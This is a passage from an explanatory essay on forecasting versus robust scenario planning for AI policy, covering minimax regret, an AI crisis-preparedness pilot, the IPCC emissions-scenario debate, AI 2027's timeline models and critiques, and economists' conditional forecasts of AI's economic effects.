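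Choosing the option with the smallest worst loss also requires no probabilities, but it gives a different answer. The government compares worst losses of 150, 60 and 45 and chooses the full programme. Compared with scalable capacity, the full programme's loss is 15 lower under rapid progress, but 30 higher under slow progress and 20 higher under moderate progress. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, says that choices made this way are often too conservative. It also finds that no method for deep uncertainty gives policy makers a unique robust answer. Even without probabilities, the government still has to decide which kind of mistake it most wants to avoid.

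Analysts can also assign probabilities to some quantities and not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain parameters within each climate-economy model, then applies minimax regret across the models, because experts disagree about how likely each model is to be right. As the title indicates, this approach favors faster emissions cuts. An analyst studying retraining could similarly average over estimates of the cost of a training place without assigning probabilities to different rates of AI progress.

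Minimax regret has an odd weakness, which the retraining table can show. Suppose officials add an emergency scheme that loses 100 under slow or moderate progress but only 10 under rapid progress. The rule would never select it, since its largest regret is 100. But it lowers the best loss in the rapid column from 45 to 10. The regret of scalable capacity there rises from 15 to 50, and that of the full programme from 0 to 35. The largest regrets of the two are now 50 and 40, so the rule picks the full programme. Nothing about either policy has changed, and the government has switched between them because of a third that it doesn't want. (Adding a more extreme scenario can also change the choice.)

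Savage knew that the rule had faults. Lempert and colleagues relay several, including that it gives a view the same weight however many people hold it, and that an unlikely disaster can have too much influence on the result. They therefore use regret to find a policy's weak points, not to make the decision, and leave the people involved to argue about which weak points they can accept.

Scalable capacity is weakest under rapid progress, so the next round of the loop would try to improve that cell. The government might agree on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a prepared action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI systems complete multi-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. If preparing to expand at such a trigger adds 2 to the loss under slow and moderate progress but lowers the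 loss under rapid progress from 60 to 50, the losses become 12, 22 and 50, and the regrets become 12, 2 and 5. The largest regret falls from 15 to 12 without anyone having to predict when the trigger will occur.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied some of these principles to AI emergencies in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They start from what a government must be able to do in a crisis instead of ranking crises by likelihood. They mainly object that governments prepare for the threats they predict will matter most, although AI is very hard to predict. Many of their examples come from Britain, where the national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that seem less likely than once in 100,000 years. Ranking had also failed Britain before. Pandemic influenza topped the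 British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. It picked three yes-or-no axes for each class. For cyberattacks these were whether somebody intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have access to the capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, taking the more severe where several fitted. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the library has only 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). The team wanted variety, and stated its axes in advance so that others could see what it had left out. A lack of variety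 skewed an older American list of capabilities, which was drawn from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them involving terrorism.

A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters ask three screening questions about a capability: does the scenario create a need for it, could a competent government put it in place in time without having prepared, and would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness from negligible to major, and its side effects from money and effort alone to severe harm to other people. For instance, if a secret model copies itself onto rented computers, the raters have to consider who would notice and whether anyone has the legal power to shut those computers down.

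The same ratings can serve governments with different priorities. Mengesha and colleagues tried five decision rules, and under each rule a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Decision rule | What a capability must do to pass in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need, be at least partly effective, and do no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, and do no severe harm |
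| Do-no-harm | Be at least partly effective, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Be at least partly effective, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Pass the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

("No-regret" is only a label here. The team didn't calculate losses or compare each capability with the best alternative.)

Most of the rules gave similar rankings, and nearly all put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems passed it in 32%, the highest share for any capability. Coordination therefore helps a little in most crises, while containment is needed less often but can be decisive. If the agreement among the other rules held up in a larger study, a government could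 start on coordination before deciding how much risk it was willing to take. The team suggests naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would cost little.

According to the ratings, all but one of the capabilities generally had to be in place beforehand. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were both useful and irreplaceable, so a government that had most of them might still fail. Far fewer capabilities were both useful and irreplaceable in the biological scenarios, where existing institutions could improvise more of the response.

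These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, nobody rated any of them more than twice, and all the human raters belonged to the team. Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The agreement among the rules is partly to be expected, since four of the five use the same test of effectiveness, and the fifth, which uses a stricter test, gives a different order. All five rules count every scenario equally, so they don't test what happens if some scenarios are more likely than others. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library therefore determines the weighting. Most of their scenarios are set in a world of fast AI progress, closer to the one that British government planners call "Take-off" than to their "Slow Burn". An official who expects slow progress could therefore object to the list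 even while accepting every rating.

Sarma and colleagues would defend the choice of hard cases by arguing that tools built for demanding scenarios often work in easier ones. This argument, like their comparison to military planning, is less convincing where preparation is expensive, as it is for the full programme in the retraining table. The pilot can't settle such cases because its ratings are too coarse to show how to divide a budget, and it includes no triggers for when to invest. It also has no simulation model and no loop in which the team revises a failing policy, so it uses only part of robust decision making.

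### Other uses on AI policy

Much recent work on AI also aims for robustness but uses less computation. In July 2026 two non-profits, Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they mapped two very different scenarios and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under either. The scenarios were a slow and a fast version of 2030, and Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* explains that the format was meant to avoid an abstract debate about probabilities. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its options open. *Stress-testing university AI governance*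 (2026) proposes a way to find where a university's AI policy breaks down.

Software is starting to support this kind of testing. *WhatIf* (2026) presents a system in which language-model agents simulate how a large population behaves, and policy makers explore the simulation together. Its designers intend it for shared reasoning rather than prediction, which fits Bankes's view of how models should be used.

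The full method seems to be rare in this field. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for a model that generates tens of thousands of AI scenarios, and its author had not seen any computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. The scenarios in one branch might all begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan but differ in what happens to the chip factories, how many chips the United States has stockpiled and whether its allies restrict exports. The proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for an Othello game by memorising the most likely sequence of moves, which is useless once the opponent plays something else. A player would be better prepared after testing a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, on billions of games to learn where it fails.

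The comparison with Othello makes the job look easier than it is. A computer can use the game's rules to work out exactly what follows from each move, but nobody has comparable rules for how governments and AI companies will react to a blockade. The proposal warns that if several think tanks build on one base model, they may all miss the same danger. It also warns that governments and companies often have reason to keep their progress secret, so an agreed trigger may become visible only when it is already time to act. Anything that takes years to build would then have to be ready beforehand, including preparations for many scenarios that never happen.

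## The case that inputs have to be forecast

No government can afford to prepare for every scenario a computer can generate, so somebody has to choose among them. People who favour forecasting would rather have experts judge in public which futures are likely than leave that judgement to whoever writes the budget. Demographers were arguing about this by 1950, and climate scientists took up the debate in 2001.

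### Projections that people use as forecasts

A population projection calculates what follows from its assumptions, so it can be wrong only through faulty arithmetic. But a ministry deciding how many schools to build needs to know how many children there will probably be, so it plans for the number in the middle projection.

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, explained how statistical agencies came to call their population figures projections while users treated them as forecasts. Until the mid-1940s nobody distinguished carefully between the two. Then birth rates rose unexpectedly and the official figures proved badly wrong. The agencies were embarrassed, but demand for the figures was too strong for them to stop publishing. They also worried that the public would lose faith in their censuses, which were far more reliable.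 Calling the figures projections protected the agencies, because they could say they had only worked out the consequences of some assumptions. Users kept treating the figures as forecasts, reasoning that a census bureau wouldn't publish useless numbers and would hardly pick assumptions it thought unreasonable.

Keyfitz described the result as a division of responsibility in which the agency answers for the calculation and the user answers for treating it as a forecast. He had some sympathy for the agencies, since nobody can guarantee a description of the future, and he thought the fiction was useful. But this arrangement leaves the forecasting to the user, who usually knows less about birth rates than the agency's staff. Keyfitz also remarked that readers who choose whichever projection has the numbers they like might as well choose from random numbers.

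Keyfitz had been harsher two years earlier, in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982). He pointed out that readers couldn't reproduce the published projections from the published assumptions, because some agencies didn't state their assumptions, others stated them only roughly, and none supplied enough data to repeat the calculation. He therefore judged the projections as forecasts. He also complained that the high and low projections agencies print beside the middle one add little if readers can't tell whether the outcome has a 50% or a 99.9% chance of falling between them.

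An agency could meet part of this criticism by publishing all its assumptions and data, but it would still have to decide which projections to publish. A demographer can correctly calculate what the population of France would be if every woman had nine children, but no agency publishes that figure. Ahlburg and Lutz ask how demographers choose a few projections from the many possible ones, if not by judging the middle one most likely. They credit the point to Harold Dorn, who made it in 1950. By the early 1980s the United Nations had more or less conceded it and described its middle projection as the more likely course of events.

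### The 2001 exchange over emissions scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needed estimates of how much greenhouse gas people would emit in the twenty-first century. Six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four stories about how the world might develop. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

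Climate researchers then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), this range was controversial because its top was so much higher than the previous top of 3.5°C. The panel did not say how likely any part of the range was, although some combinations behind high emissions, such as fast growth in both income and population, looked less likely than others. A minister could not tell from the range whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or something to plan for.

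The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that if experts did not assign probabilities to scenarios, somebody else would, though he accepted that the probabilities would be subjective. Officials have to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and he expected that without odds from experts they would pick a scenario that suited them or treat all the scenarios as equally likely. The IPCC later summarised the worry as being that officials would guess without the established techniques experts can use to limit known biases in such judgements. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) repeats Schneider's 2002 point that telling policy makers a meteorite can destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how probable it is.

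Events soon supported him. In July 2001 two climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, published a probability range for warming that assumed 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. Even equal weights make the result depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the possibilities. The panel sorted its scenarios into four families and six groups, and one family, which described rapid economic growth, contained three of the groups. Weighting the families equally gives that kind of world a 25% chance, while weighting the groups equally gives it 50%.

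Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that year. In the natural sciences, they argued, probabilities come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often coal use doubles. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, has a true value that better evidence can narrow down, but emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made about family size, technology and law. The scenarios describe what would follow from different choices, and Grübler and Nakićenović thought that attaching odds to them would make expert opinion look like measurement. In a later reply, Grübler and other IPCC contributors added that the panel's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate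 forecast was well enough accepted to pass review.

Nakićenović developed the case with three co-authors in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They accept probabilities for many physical quantities but find them less convincing for social drivers, which change over time and depend on one another. The twentieth century differed in important ways from the nineteenth, so past trends may be a poor guide to the twenty-first. They also fear that officials will find the expert probabilities that fit their existing values most credible, and will treat a published distribution as a fact about the world. Decisions based on it could then misdirect money.

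People also react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this kind of behaviour largely intractable for prediction. A forecast of high emissions becomes less accurate if it frightens governments into cutting them. This effect is probably weak for global emissions, because no single document changes them much. It could be stronger for AI, where a forecast of rapid progress might attract investment that speeds progress up.

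Grübler and Nakićenović are right that nobody can measure the frequency of future societies, but Schneider was asking for degrees of belief, which the panel already used elsewhere. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities* called subjective judgement unavoidable for many potentially important climatic events. If scientists may state a degree of belief about a runaway greenhouse effect, which nobody has observed on Earth either, they need a further reason to refuse to state one about population growth. Poor knowledge of society is a reason for a very wide distribution. Grübler and Nakićenović have a stronger case when they question whether such a wide distribution would help anybody than when they make claims about the nature of probability.

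### Attempts to assign the probabilities

Several groups still tried to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming. The IPCC reports that one team of economists and climate modellers put the 90% limits at 1.1 and 4.5°C. Wigley and Raper got 1.7 to 4.9°C. The limits differ, but both ranges exclude the panel's top figure of 5.8°C. Schneider wanted officials to have this kind of information.

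Anyone assigning probabilities to scenarios first has to say what each scenario represents. A scenario that specifies emissions to the tonne has almost no chance of coming true. According to the IPCC's summary, Dessai and Hulme argued that a scenario can still represent a cluster of similar futures, and that people can judge some clusters more likely than others.

Ho and colleagues built a method on such comparisons. They divided possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked climate experts to compare them two at a time, saying which was more likely and by how much. They could then calculate probabilities from the ratios. With only three ranges, for example, an expert might think the middle one twice as likely as the low one and four times as likely as the high one. The odds would then be 4 to 2 to 1, which gives the middle range a probability of about 57%, the low range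 29% and the high range 14%. Six ranges make 15 pairs, more than the calculation needs, so the researchers could use the extra answers to check whether each expert was consistent.

They analysed the answers of 66 experts, who assumed that climate policy would stay weak. Hardly anyone treated the ranges as equally likely. The median expert expected emissions of about 58 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with roughly 40 billion now, while six computer models in another study had a median of 87 billion. Only three experts put their own median within the range of the scenario family that relied most on fossil fuels, and none went higher. (Climate modellers have since retired the highest emissions scenario.)

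This is good evidence that equal weights misrepresent what experts believe, but weaker evidence about emissions. Most of the experts in the first of the three studies had worked on the scenarios, and Ho and colleagues suggest that group-think may explain some of the agreement. The experts still differed widely and did not expect their colleagues to share their answers. Some people declined to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

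A more recent method, from *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), avoids asking anyone about the future. A climate-economy model can give a range of temperatures for any one path of emissions cuts. An overall forecast also requires the probability of each path, which is P(x) in the earlier formula. The paper estimates P(x) in two ways.

The first uses 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne, which in theory is the tax governments should charge. The highest estimate implies a tax bill far larger than the world economy, so the researchers remove the extremes or give them less weight. The remaining estimates average about $157 per tonne of carbon. Governments have ignored this advice for decades, and the researchers estimate that they effectively charge $50 to $70. The researchers therefore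 shift the distribution down until its average matches the real price, keeping its shape as far as possible. Each price then corresponds to a speed of emissions cuts, and each speed to a range of temperatures.

The second uses the real carbon price and an upper limit on what the world would spend, roughly what it now spends on health care, instead of the economists' advice. Many distributions fit those two facts, so the researchers choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds the least information beyond them.

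The two methods give similar answers. Rebonato and colleagues put the chance of holding warming to 1.5°C at no more than a few per cent, the median warming in 2100 at about 2.75°C, and the chance of exceeding 3°C at 35–40%. They find the agreement reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent, since both use the same carbon price and climate-economy model. The price also depends on a forecast of how much of the world's emissions carbon markets will cover. Coverage is about 20%, which would put the effective price at $20 to $40, and the researchers raised the price by assuming that coverage will grow to 30% or 40%. They report that halving the price or nearly doubling it changes the results relatively little.

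Grübler and Nakićenović's objection still applies to the method's central step, which turns a political choice into a probability by assuming that politicians will keep ignoring economists about as much as they have so far. That assumption may well be right, and anyone who disagrees can at least see what to change, which was impossible when users implicitly gave every scenario the same weight.

### Dividing a limited budget

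The strongest argument for forecasting inputs comes from budgets. Suppose a government has $10 billion to divide between preparing for rapid AI progress and preparing for slow progress. Money spent on one is of no use for the other, and each extra billion does less good than the one before. A simple way to write this is to let the benefit of spending m billion be a · ln(m), where a measures how much is at stake and ln is the natural logarithm, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected benefit is

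p · a_rapid · ln(m) + (1 − p) · a_slow · ln(10 − m).

This is largest when

m / (10 − m) = (p · a_rapid) / ((1 − p) · a_slow).

Suppose the government spends $7 billion preparing for rapid progress and $3 billion preparing for slow progress. If the stakes are equal, that division is best only for someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 70%. If five times as much is at stake under rapid progress, the figure falls to about 32%. An even split isn't neutral either, since with equal stakes it implies a forecast of 50%. Even if officials say they have no view about the odds, their budget makes sense only if some combination of odds and stakes justifies it, and others can ask them whether they believe that combination.

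Some decisions can't be divided, such as how high a city builds a sea wall. Ho and colleagues note that flood planners often aim for a very low yearly chance of flooding, such as 1 in 100, and that whether a plan meets the target depends heavily on the most extreme projections of sea level. Those projections can depend on the most extreme emissions. An engineer can't tell how high to build from high scenarios that have no probabilities attached. Investors have a similar problem. The price of a coastal power station is an average of what it would earn in different futures, weighted by their probabilities, so Rebonato and colleagues argue that it can't be valued without probabilities.

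Planners who use regret can reply that minimax regret divides the $10 billion without anyone supplying p, and that officials didn't necessarily believe a particular p just because it would have led to the same division. Lempert and colleagues would bring in probabilities at the end, to describe the risks that remain. An analyst might find, for example, that one policy beats another whenever climate sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. Officials then only have to judge which is more likely, and don't need a full probability distribution.

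That makes the forecast smaller, but the officials still have to make it. Lempert and colleagues also concede that starting from probabilities is probably more useful when there are few opportunities to hedge against several dangers at once. A tight budget limits those opportunities.

### AI 2027 and its timelines model

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts its inputs openly. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has systems far more capable than people. The group, which also runs a tabletop exercise, published supporting forecasts of computing power, security and the speed of AI progress. It described 2027 as the most likely year for the central events, but the authors' median dates were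 somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Many readers took the year in the title as the prediction, much as Keyfitz's users took the middle projection.

The timelines model, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled people, and defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024.

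To turn this trend into a date, the forecasters estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly the horizon would double. They also allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research. Since they were unsure of all these quantities, they gave each one a probability distribution, and a computer drew values from the distributions thousands of times. Each set of values produced a date, and the spread of the dates was the forecast. In a second version, they estimated when AI systems would match experts on a set of research engineering tests, then added time for the ways real work is harder than the tests.

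In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was an assumption used in a large share of the runs, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all the doublings together take

d · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d.

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. A system that starts with a 15-minute horizon and needs 20 doublings, which would bring it to more than a century of working time, gets there in about 44 months. If its starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, less than a second, it would need ten more doublings but would arrive only four months later. Under ordinary exponential growth, those ten doublings would add 50 months. The date in these runs therefore depended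 largely on the shrinking doubling time and hardly at all on the measured starting point, for which there was much more evidence. titotal also showed that quite different curves fit METR's few data points and lead to very different dates.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea that doublings should get faster. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. And an AI system that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if such systems are possible, the curve must eventually bend upwards. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or that 10% is the right figure.

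In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which represents how computing power, human labour and AI labour contribute to research, and so how much partial automation speeds up the next step. Its date for the full automation of coding was roughly three years later than the April model's, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group's update for the first quarter of 2026 then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

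Planners who distrust forecasts can argue that dates which moved by years in both directions within twelve months are a poor basis for any programme that takes five years to build. The forecasters can reply that a government that refused to give a date would have been just as uncertain, and titotal would have had no written forecast to correct. The group has also put the new model online with adjustable inputs, so a reader who expects computing power to grow more slowly can enter a lower figure and see how far the date moves.

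## The case for forecasting inputs and effects separately

People who hold the third position want more forecasts about AI to have adjustable inputs like these. They ask experts separately how likely each input is and what would follow from it, and publish every P(x) and every P(Y | x) as well as the total.

The labour economist in the unemployment example put the overall chance of a rise above 2 points at 0.5. A minister who finds that figure too low can't tell whether the economist expects slow automation or expects displaced workers to find new jobs easily. If the economist also publishes the weights and the conditional chances, the minister can replace the weights with those of somebody who knows more about AI and keep the economist's judgement of the labour market. Planners who reject probabilities for inputs can use the conditional chances alone.

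### Forecasting questions for long-range scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Philip Tetlock led a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and the team's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts who could see classified information. But even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. They also need questions that someone who could see the future could answer without asking for clarification. Questions such as "Will China threaten American interests?" fail this "clairvoyance test".

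Scenarios can address vague questions, but Scoblic and Tetlock thought they usually covered too much. RAND had just described four possible Chinas of 2050, from triumphant to imploding, and a strategist who has to prepare for all four can hardly act. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore proposed question clusters, sets of short-term forecasting questions whose answers would suggest which scenario was emerging. For a triumphant China, they would ask whether China would control Itu Aba, an island Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when Chinese state television would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If forecasters raised the chance of a takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, but that alone shouldn't change American strategy. The strategy might need to change if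 the forecasts for the whole cluster moved the same way.

A question cluster has some advantages over the lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, that intelligence agencies already kept. Its questions are precise enough that nobody can argue afterwards about what counts as "large", and their variety stops one dramatic event from carrying too much weight. Because people forecast the answers, a warning can also come before the event itself.

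Others were trying similar methods at the time. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) used crowd forecasts of measurable trends to judge which policy scenarios for 2025 were becoming more likely. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* used visa numbers as an indicator of skilled migration and machine learning job postings as an indicator of commercial investment in AI research.

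The difficulty with all of these is linking the short-term answer to the long-term scenario. Chinese growth above 10% in 2023 is evidence for a triumphant China in 2050 only if such growth is more likely in that scenario than otherwise. If it is three times as likely, a yes triples the scenario's odds. Someone has to estimate this likelihood ratio, and a convincing story may lead them to set it much higher than the evidence supports.

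### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, tried to measure this link for the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named events they thought at least 10% likely that would change this probability a lot. The chance of a later event could depend on an earlier one having happened, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. For each question, eight superforecasters estimated the chance of a yes and how likely they would consider extinction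 after a yes or a no.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

VOI = H(p) − q · H(p₁) − (1 − q) · H(p₀).

Here p is the forecaster's present probability for the long-term outcome, q is the chance of a yes to the short-term question, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the forecaster would hold after a yes or a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

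H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty measure is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The law of total probability requires that p = q · p₁ + (1 − q) · p₀, where q is the probability that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts given a yes and a no. So a forecaster who would raise p after either answer should raise it now.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance. One question has an even chance of a yes, and its answer would move the estimate to either 35% or 5%. Its value of information is about 0.11. Another question has a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 90%, while a no would leave it at about 19%. Its value of information is only about 0.017, because a yes is so unlikely.

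McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The best question in the whole comparison was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It reached 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The interviews therefore produced much better questions, but answering even the best of them would resolve little of the uncertainty about 2100.

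The study was small. All the experts were very worried about extinction and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. The superforecasters seemed to learn more from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. The rankings depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and most of those predictions can't be checked until at least 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction with and without four of the most informative events.

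All this took more than 20 interviews and a lot of careful drafting, so Dai and colleagues tested whether language models could write the questions. They gave eight models recent news about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, every model had to propose an intermediate question whose answer would be known within a given 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when the answer became known. The three best models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. However, more capable models wrote more informative questions, and the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

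### A survey of economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough attempt so far to ask for both parts of a forecast about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent.

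Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. The table summarizes each description, and its last row gives the average probability the economists assigned to it.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Beats every human freelancer |
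| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do it as fast as most people in any American home | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

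In the scenarios, a capability counted only if an AI system could match a human professional's reliability without costing more. The scenario descriptions left out adoption, so an economist could expect rapid progress and still think that regulators or cautious managers would keep the technology out of most workplaces. On average, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability and the public gave it 18.1%.

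Respondents then forecast the American economy twice over, once without assuming any scenario and once for each scenario in turn. These are the economists' median forecasts:

| | Level in 2025 | Unconditional forecast | Forecast if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
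| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people give up looking, and those people are not counted in the unemployment rate. The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even under rapid progress.

The economists' written explanations help explain these modest figures. Many expected AI to take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The economists were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than in the others, and their median range for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario was 1.0% to 7.0%. AI experts expected 5.3% growth a year for the same scenario and period. No group's median was close to the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

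The separate answers fit together. For 2025–2029, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which matches the forecast they gave directly. (Medians don't have to combine this neatly.) Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers for contradictions and asked people to correct them.

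The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but still expected ordinary growth, because they thought even very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, includes a tool that lets readers compare their own forecasts with the economists'.

### What the economists disagree about

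Separate answers also let researchers ask whether people disagree about AI or about the economy. Karger and colleagues did this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean).

In the unemployment example, suppose the share of displaced workers who find no new job is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, instead of fixed at 0.2.

| Share of work automated | Weight | Outcome at 0.1 | Outcome at 0.4 | Mean | Variance |
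|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 | 5.06 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 20.25 |

The law of total variance divides the uncertainty into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | x)] + Var(E[Y | x]).

The first term, the variance within scenarios, is the weighted average of the last column, 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5.06 + 0.1 × 20.25 = 4.78. This much variance would remain, on average, even if an economist knew exactly how much work AI would automate. The second term, the variance between scenarios, measures how far the three means lie from the overall mean of 3.125 and comes to 3.52. The total is 8.30, so about 58% of the variance lies within scenarios.

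Either doubt or disagreement could produce the same 4.78. If two economists each give 0.1 and 0.4 an equal chance, they agree completely and are both unsure. If one is certain of 0.1 and the other is certain of 0.4, neither has any doubt about the labour market, and the whole 4.78 is disagreement. Karger and colleagues separated these cases by fitting a probability distribution to each respondent's answers. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–2029, they found:

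| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% |

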